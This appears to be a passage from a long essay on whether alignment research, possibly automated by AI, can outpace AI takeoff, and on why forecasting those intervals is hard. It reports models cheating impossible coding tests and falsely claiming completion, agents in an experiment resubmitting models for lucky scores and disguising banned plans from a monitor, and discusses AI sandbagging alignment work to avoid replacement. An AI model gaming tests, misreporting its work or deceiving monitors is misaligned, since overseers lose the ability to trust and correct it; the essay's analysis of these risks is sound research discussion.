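Alexander's main reason for hope is that AI may be able to do this research. On Astral Codex Ten he considers the "dumbest AI that can solve the alignment problem". It might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies of it for the equivalent of centuries. A million top researchers could probably solve the problem in that time, so the copies probably could too. If this AI arrives before any AI that could take people past the point of no return, it can solve the problem for them.

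The copies would help with work that can be divided up. Running them faster than a human thinks would also shorten the theoretical work, but neither would speed up an experiment that takes a month to run.

Partly because of this argument, Alexander sees a 20 percent chance that the first AI systems past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. He would say 50 percent if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

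OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar plan. It intended to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align stronger systems step by step. Leike still favours this approach. He argues that people only have to align a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. That should be much easier, because they can understand work in their own field. He says Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code by January 2026.

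### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this plan at Anthropic. They chose ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and asked AI agents to train them out of small models. For each failure, the experiment ran as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
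2. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring AI read the code and rejected any method that used the test data or copied a stronger model.
4. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.
5. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

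The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model from 60 to 70 out of 100 would therefore score a quarter. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

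For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the models behaved better in almost all of the longer conversations designed to provoke each failure.

The agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method, and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a person. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck.

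Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. This is the most relevant result for Alexander's argument, because a weaker AI improved a stronger one, as the plan requires. But the difference in ability was small, and people chose the ten failures and how to measure them.

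In repeat runs on sycophancy, the full system achieved only 23 to 29 percent of the possible improvement. The agents could try so many methods only because each took half an hour. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for a week, five agents each testing one method at a time would need 30 weeks for 150 attempts. They could use more chips to run more tests at once, but they would still have to wait a week for any results. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a general problem, with alignment improving more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

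### Research that nobody can check

The experiment covered failures that people already know how to measure. The harder part of alignment research is deciding whether a system is safe when no test can settle the question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI could get this badly wrong even if it were trying to help.

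Researchers can't put a powerful AI in charge of something dangerous to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to judge from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. If human judgement on such questions has systematic flaws, an AI that learns from human approval will pick up those flaws. It will also learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so its remaining mistakes will be the ones they are least likely to notice.

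Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose five tests each have a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000. But if all five rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as one in ten. Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their blind spots, so a million of them could agree on a safety assessment and provide little more evidence than one.

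Bowkis and colleagues cite signs of trouble in current models. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. People can catch these errors fairly easily because the task is impossible, but they would have more trouble catching a subtle error in a thousand-page argument that a new kind of AI is safe.

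Human scientists make systematic mistakes as well. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory. Physics recovered because physicists could be wrong for decades without disaster. A company that wrongly concludes that a superintelligence is safe might not have time to find its mistake.

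Leike replies that researchers can make much of the work measurable, and can compensate for an AI's poor judgement by letting it try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. That would deal with random errors, but repeating an experiment doesn't help if every copy of the AI misreads the result in the same way. Using models from different companies might help, unless they had all learned from much the same data.

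So AI could speed up the research without giving people good reason to trust the results any sooner. If the agents produced a method in 2031 but human experts needed until 2036 to be convinced that it works, a government that insisted on the experts' approval would gain little from the agents' speed, and would be under pressure to accept the AI's own assessment. Windows on Theory adds that companies will meanwhile keep using AI for increasingly important work, including the research that makes it more capable.

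### Deliberate failure

An AI with goals of its own might sandbag alignment research, meaning do it badly on purpose, because success could lead people to replace it with a system that didn't share those goals. Alexander's argument fails if an AI that can sandbag without being caught arrives before one that can solve alignment.

He thinks sandbagging would be harder than it sounds. A misaligned AI would also want its successors to share its goals, so it would need to solve alignment for itself while giving people a false solution. People might catch it with lie detectors or by offering one AI a reward for exposing another. But this argument assumes the AI cares about its successors. An AI that only wanted high ratings from its supervisors could submit convincing but worthless work without doing any secret research.

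In Anthropic's experiment, monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposal, for example by disguising a banned plan. None of the paper's reported results came from the flagged methods. These figures count only the cheating that the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

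### Comparing the two times

Whether a solution comes in time depends on how the two intervals are related as well as on how long each lasts. Suppose AI comes to hold more power than humanity 1, 4 or 10 years after human-level AI, and people need 2, 5 or 20 years from the same starting point to solve the control problem. Each length is equally likely. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. If the two intervals are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations:

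| Time to solve control | AI outmatches humanity after 1 year | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | too late | in time | in time |
| 5 years | too late | too late | in time |
| 20 years | too late | too late | too late |

People solve the control problem in time in three of the nine.

But the two intervals might rise and fall together. If AI is very good at research, it could speed up both its own development and the work on control. The possible pairs would then be 1 year to superhuman AI and 2 to a solution, 4 and 5, or 10 and 20, and the solution would come too late in all three. So faster alignment research isn't enough if the same AI also speeds up AI development.

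Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument about slow takeoffs suggests the opposite relationship. If more people join the work when they have longer to see the danger, the longest takeoff might go with the shortest time to a solution. Takeoffs of 1, 4 and 10 would then be paired with solution times of 20, 5 and 2, and people would succeed in one case out of three.

Now suppose governments delay AI's rise to power by two years while work on control continues at the same pace. AI outmatches humanity after 3, 6 or 12 years instead:

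| How the two times are related | In time without the delay | In time with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Rise together | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| One rises as the other falls | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The delay helps most when the times rise together, because in two of those three cases people were only a year late. If they had needed 4, 8 and 20 years instead of 2, 5 and 20, the same delay would not have been enough in any of the three cases. A short delay is therefore valuable if people would otherwise finish slightly too late, but nobody knows whether they would.

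The table also assumes that the delay doesn't hold up the work on control. If all of that work needed stronger systems, building them two years later would also delay the solution by two years, and the gap between the two would stay the same. The case for slowing down is strongest if researchers still have a lot to learn from the models they have.

### Buying time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, urged companies to slow the growth in AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026). He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in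 democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments then to seek a worldwide agreement.

The example shows how a year or two could matter as much as Amodei says. Any delay longer than one year would produce the right-hand column of the table. But that depends on people being close to a solution, which Lifland denies. If he is right that people need many more years, Amodei's delay would mostly postpone the danger.

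In a second essay at the end of November, Amodei offered to have Anthropic wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. The waits would add up to 84 days, which wouldn't change any result in the example. Amodei called the offer an experiment and a first small step, so it may reflect what one company will do alone more than what he thinks is needed.

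Alexander thinks a well-designed agreement between the United States and China could create a delay of 20 to 50 years. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, and both would develop AI slowly enough for researchers to test every generation thoroughly. He gives such an agreement a 40 percent chance before the point of no return. In the example, with a 20-year delay, the solution would come first in all nine combinations.

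Waiting has risks of its own. Alexander puts the chance that humanity destroys itself during a 30-year pause at 5 percent from biological weapons, 5 percent from nuclear weapons and 5 percent from social decline, or about 14 percent altogether. He calls these invented numbers. At the same yearly rate, a two-year delay would carry a risk of about 1 percent, so it would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of solving the control problem in time by only a few percentage points. He considers pauses of around five years clearly worthwhile and is less sure about thirty. A badly designed pause could also let computing power accumulate, so that AI would advance very quickly once the pause ended.

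The political objections are harder to answer with a calculation. Amodei opposes a complete stop because it would deny people the benefits of AI and might let authoritarian states build it first. He wants any slowdown to preserve the lead that the United States and its allies have over China. Lifland replies that this lead is much shorter than the years of slowdown required, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

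Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. An American plan to keep China behind gives China little reason to join, and without China the United States can't safely slow down for longer than its lead.

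Even a successful agreement would only provide time. Windows on Theory doubts that a pause is feasible and isn't confident that governments would use it well, because they have done little to prepare so far. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful that effort could help. Transformer quotes him as writing that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and reports his estimate that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent.

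## Why are these intervals so hard to estimate in advance?

Forecasts of both intervals differ by decades. More data would narrow the gap, but part of the difficulty comes from what people are trying to estimate and would remain no matter how much data they had.

### AI reaches human level more than once

An AI can be superhuman at one task and poor at another, so there may be no single day on which AI reaches human level. For example, AI might match a firm's staff at translation in 2026, programming in 2028, bookkeeping in 2029, negotiating with suppliers in 2033 and running a project from start to finish in 2036. If superintelligence then arrived in 2038, the takeoff would have lasted 12 years measured from the first skill, nine from the third and two from the last.

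By 2036, AI would have been far better than any human translator for years. The first system to match people at everything would therefore already be superhuman at most things, and much of the progress toward superintelligence would have happened before AI officially reached human level.

Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that defining human-level AI precisely takes a lot of work. Without a precise definition, forecasters end up predicting slightly different things. Even a precise definition can miss what happens, because a new technology often replaces a job without doing the same tasks. For example, portable music players didn't automate concert halls, but gave people another way to listen to music.

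One remedy is to ask forecasters about several definitions and combine their answers into an index. This takes more work, and forecasters find it dull to answer five nearly identical questions. An easier remedy is to publish all the dates. Someone who knew the firm's five dates could work out the length of the takeoff from whichever start point mattered to them.

### The start may become known late

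Even if everyone agreed on a definition, the public might not learn immediately that a system had met it. The Metaculus question *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours* asks how long before the public found out historians will decide the system came online. In November 2025, the median answer from 60 forecasters was about 50 days. They gave a 25 percent chance of a delay shorter than about nine days and a 25 percent chance of one longer than just over seven months, including a 17 percent chance of one longer than nearly 14 months.

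In the eight-month history, a 50-day delay would take up a fifth of the takeoff. A 14-month delay would last longer than the whole takeoff, so superintelligence would exist before the public knew that AI had reached human level. In the thirty-year history, neither delay would matter much.

Such a delay could arise because a company uses a new model internally for months before releasing it, or because nobody has tried the model on the right tasks. Companies could shorten it by reporting what their unreleased models can do. Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to be reluctant to do this, because the information might help competitors or invite regulation. They suggest that companies make a joint commitment to share it, or that governments arrange the sharing.

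### The tests run out

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR may therefore be unable to distinguish a model that can do a week's work from one that can do a month's, a difference that could matter a great deal in a takeoff.

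Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. If METR wanted 50 tasks that each take a person six months, and timed three people on each, it would need 75 person-years of work and would wait at least six months for results. In an eight-month takeoff, the test would be ready shortly before superintelligence arrived. Also, tasks that no person could ever do can't be measured in hours of human work.

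Other tests have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Models may also have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, questions that a program generates during the test, and secret question sets. These would make it easier to follow AI through the human level but would help much less near superintelligence, where the testers may not know the right answers.

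### Why two median dates don't give a median gap

It is tempting to estimate the length of the takeoff by taking a median date for superintelligence and subtracting a median date for human-level AI. The result can be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster considers three histories equally likely:

| History | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| B | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |
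| C | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |
| Median | 2032 | 2040 | 2 years |

The median dates are eight years apart, but the median gap is two years. The eight-year figure runs from the start of the takeoff in history B to its end in history A, and the takeoff doesn't last eight years in any of the three histories.

Averages don't have this problem. The average dates are 2035 and 2040, five years apart, and the average gap is also five years. But a small chance of an extremely long gap can greatly raise an average. Suppose a forecaster thinks ten gaps equally likely: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 100 years. The median is three years and the average is 13.2. If the longest gap were 1,000 years, the average would rise to 103.2 and the median would still be three. A government preparing for a fast takeoff would learn more from the four-in-ten chance of a gap of two years or less than from either average.

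Even a full set of dates for each event doesn't determine the gap between them. If A and B in the table swapped their superintelligence dates, human-level AI in 2028 would lead to superintelligence in 2034, and human-level AI in 2032 would lead to it in 2040. The gaps would then be 6, 8 and 1 years, with a median of six. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely on the chance of each event in each year, yet one could expect a takeoff three times as long as the other does. To learn how long they expect the gap to be, someone has to ask them directly.

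### Nobody may be left to settle the question

Weather forecasters improve because they soon find out whether it rained, but someone who forecasts the length of a takeoff may have to wait decades. Tereick, in *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, explains that when nobody can wait for the result, organisers can't pay forecasters for accuracy, give them feedback or identify the best ones.

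If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to settle forecasting questions or collect prizes. As Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* puts it, "Dead people can't get paid". A forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore answer as if no catastrophe will happen. Sempere describes the same problem with good outcomes. If AI makes everyone unimaginably rich, a prize for having predicted it is worth little, so forecasters gain more by predicting that it won't. If either extreme is more likely after a fast takeoff, prizes will tend to reward forecasts of a slow takeoff.

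Rare events make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones even when everyone survives. Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2 percent chance of a pandemic each year. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better:

(forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a forecast is scored by its squared error, so lower is better. In a year without a pandemic, a forecaster who correctly said 2 percent scores 0.0004, while one who said zero scores 0. The second forecaster stays ahead until the first pandemic, which takes 50 years on average. Over 50 years with exactly one pandemic, their totals are 0.98 and 1.00, so the better forecaster leads by only 0.02.

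A takeoff will probably happen only once, if at all. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question produces a single result, so it takes many questions to judge whether someone's probabilities are accurate. If a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and the takeoff lasts five months, the forecast may have been wrong or may have been reasonable.

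Past long-range forecasts give only limited reason to trust estimates of these intervals. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance when they looked about five years ahead. Sempere compares this with a 2023 study in which experts looked 25 years ahead and achieved a Brier score of 0.07, much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 percent. But they were predicting features of world politics that change slowly, whereas a fast takeoff would be sudden.

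Organisers can get quicker results by scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, as *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes. They might ask what another group will think a year from now about the length of the takeoff, and pay the winners at the end of the year. This rewards careful work only if the other group is well informed. If both groups share a mistake, they will predict each other accurately and still be wrong about AI.

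### A council to decide the answer

Some questions have an answer that nobody has worked out. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* rule out most questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, with exceptions for important ones. Working out how much of the labour done in 2023 has since been automated would take a research project.

The research group Arb, which drew up *AI safety forecasting questions* in 2023, suggested that a "resolution council" give its best estimate of the answer to such questions, based on the evidence available when each one closed. One question is whether at least 85 percent of alignment researchers will consider alignment solved by 2028, 2033, 2037 or 2042. If nobody had run a suitable survey by then, the council would estimate what one would have found.

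A council could also judge whether AI could do things that nobody has tried. Suppose someone had forecast in 2000 that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play the board game Othello better than any person. If the technology existed by 2020 but nobody had built the program, the forecast would be wrong on a strict reading, but a council could decide that the program had been possible. Similarly, the important date in a takeoff may be when AI could first do a job, rather than when an employer first let it.

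Some of Arb's questions require the council to imagine a different history. One is how far a limit on the size of American training runs would set the United States back against China after five years. Suppose that, with the limit in place, the largest American run is ten times the size of the largest Chinese one. If the council thinks it would otherwise have been a hundred times the size, it would conclude that the limit has reduced the American lead by nine tenths. But the council can observe only the tenfold lead, and has to guess what the lead would have been without the limit.

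The weakness of this idea is that the council may know no more than the forecasters. Arb acknowledged this for a question about how dangerous the first much larger training run would be, and thought using a council there would somewhat defeat the point. Forecasters would then be predicting the members' opinions, including their mistakes. Somebody also has to pay and replace the members for decades, and the council can't rule after a catastrophe that kills them.

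Metaculus' *Self resolving question methods* describes a way to use judges less often. Forecasters first make predictions without seeing anyone else's, then see the group's forecast and revise their own. If the group's final forecast is at most 2 percent or at least 98 percent, that settles the question. Otherwise, three judges must agree unanimously. This would save work on easy questions, but the hardest questions about a takeoff would probably still go to the judges, who might well disagree.

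Metaculus later used some of Arb's questions in a series on the future of AI, which covered subjects such as AI labs' safety teams and the European Union's AI Act. Forecasts on these subjects are much easier to check than forecasts of the length of a takeoff.

### Forecasts can change what happens

The length of the takeoff depends on what companies and governments choose to do, and forecasts can influence those choices. Suppose that in 2034 forecasters see an 80 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. Alarmed governments restrict training runs, and the takeoff lasts six years. The forecast looks wrong, but it may have been right about what would have happened without the restrictions. Sempere calls this a prevention paradox. Forecasts can also help shorten the takeoff, if investors who expect a quick one spend more on chips.

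A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if some other event happens. For example, imagine two forecasters who both see a 10 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than two years if the United States and China sign a treaty to slow AI, and a 50 percent chance if they don't. The first thinks a treaty is 80 percent likely and the second thinks it is 20 percent likely. Their overall chances of a short takeoff are:

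- First forecaster: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%
- Second forecaster: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

They disagree only about diplomacy, though they seem to disagree about AI. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* lists as an advantage of conditional forecasts that people can use them without first agreeing on the overall level of risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend them for a related reason. Telling a minister that an event is 20 percent likely doesn't help the minister decide what to do unless the minister also knows how each option would change that probability.

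If the two countries sign the treaty, nobody can score the conditional forecasts of what would have happened without it. A difference between the forecasts with and without a treaty also doesn't show that the treaty causes it. Governments may be most likely to sign one when AI is already advancing alarmingly fast. Short takeoffs could then be more common with a treaty than without, even if every treaty slowed AI down.

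Forecasters also have to decide what to assume about everything the condition doesn't mention, such as how much companies spend on safety. *AI safety forecasting questions* sets out two options. Forecasters can assume a typical value for each factor, which is easier, but each forecaster will imagine a different typical world. Or they can average over all the possibilities, which has a clearer meaning but is harder.

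### Twenty-two people look for their disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to find out why people disagree so much about the danger from AI. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent among the worried participants and rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

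Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median probability was 88 percent in the worried group and 90 percent among the sceptics. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a main source of disagreement between the groups is how long AI will take to go far beyond people in every relevant domain. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. So the 405 years between the two medians reflects more than disagreement about the takeoff.

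Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people even after AI could do most intellectual work. They tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Both starting points are hard to test before a takeoff begins.

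The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would discover an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But by their own estimates, even one of the top questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. Near-term economic effects, which many people watch closely, weren't among the strong candidates. The worried participants would learn mostly from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would learn mostly from new lethal technologies or AI systems that sought power in harmful ways.

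There were only 22 participants, so a different selection could easily have changed the medians. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had also suggested some of the worried participants. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a few more years of ordinary AI progress will lead people to agree on the length of the takeoff. Most of the questions will have answers in 2030, and we can then see which group predicted the near future better.

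### Forecasting in smaller steps

Forecasters can get feedback sooner by dividing the interval at milestones. Arb's list includes the time from when a model solves 75 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems to when AI can do 45 percent of programming work, measured by economic value. A forecaster who estimates several such gaps correctly is more credible about the next one.

Sempere calls relying on skill at short-term forecasting a Faustian bargain, because that skill may not carry over to long-term forecasts. Assuming that things will change more slowly than people think is useful in most years but could be disastrous at the start of a takeoff.

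Milestones can also help compare the length of the takeoff with the time needed to solve the control problem. Another question on Arb's list is what share of alignment researchers will consider alignment solved at the end of the first year in which AI companies' revenue reaches 0.2, 2 or 20 percent of American output. This measures progress on control against the growth of AI, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess the date of either. Revenue is only a rough guide to what AI can do, but researchers could ask the same question using a capability milestone.

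Forecasters should also give ranges and state the start point, end point and conditions. For example, a forecast of Alexander's superhuman gap, assuming no government restricts training, might be a 10 percent chance of less than six months, a median of three years and a 10 percent chance of more than 25 years. The range should be wider than the range from any one model, because the truth may be something nobody has thought of. Sempere suspects this is common in AI, since observers generally failed to foresee the rise of large language models.

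Finally, people can check early indicators on a fixed schedule and decide in advance what would make them change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking several at once, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete alone, scores on private tests, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. One of their triggers for no longer assuming slow progress is an AI that can finish, without help, software projects lasting several weeks.

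How often people check matters if the takeoff is short. An eight-month takeoff that began at a random time of year would have a one-in-three chance of falling entirely between two annual reviews. With reviews every three months, at least two would happen during the takeoff, and the second would come at least two months before superintelligence.
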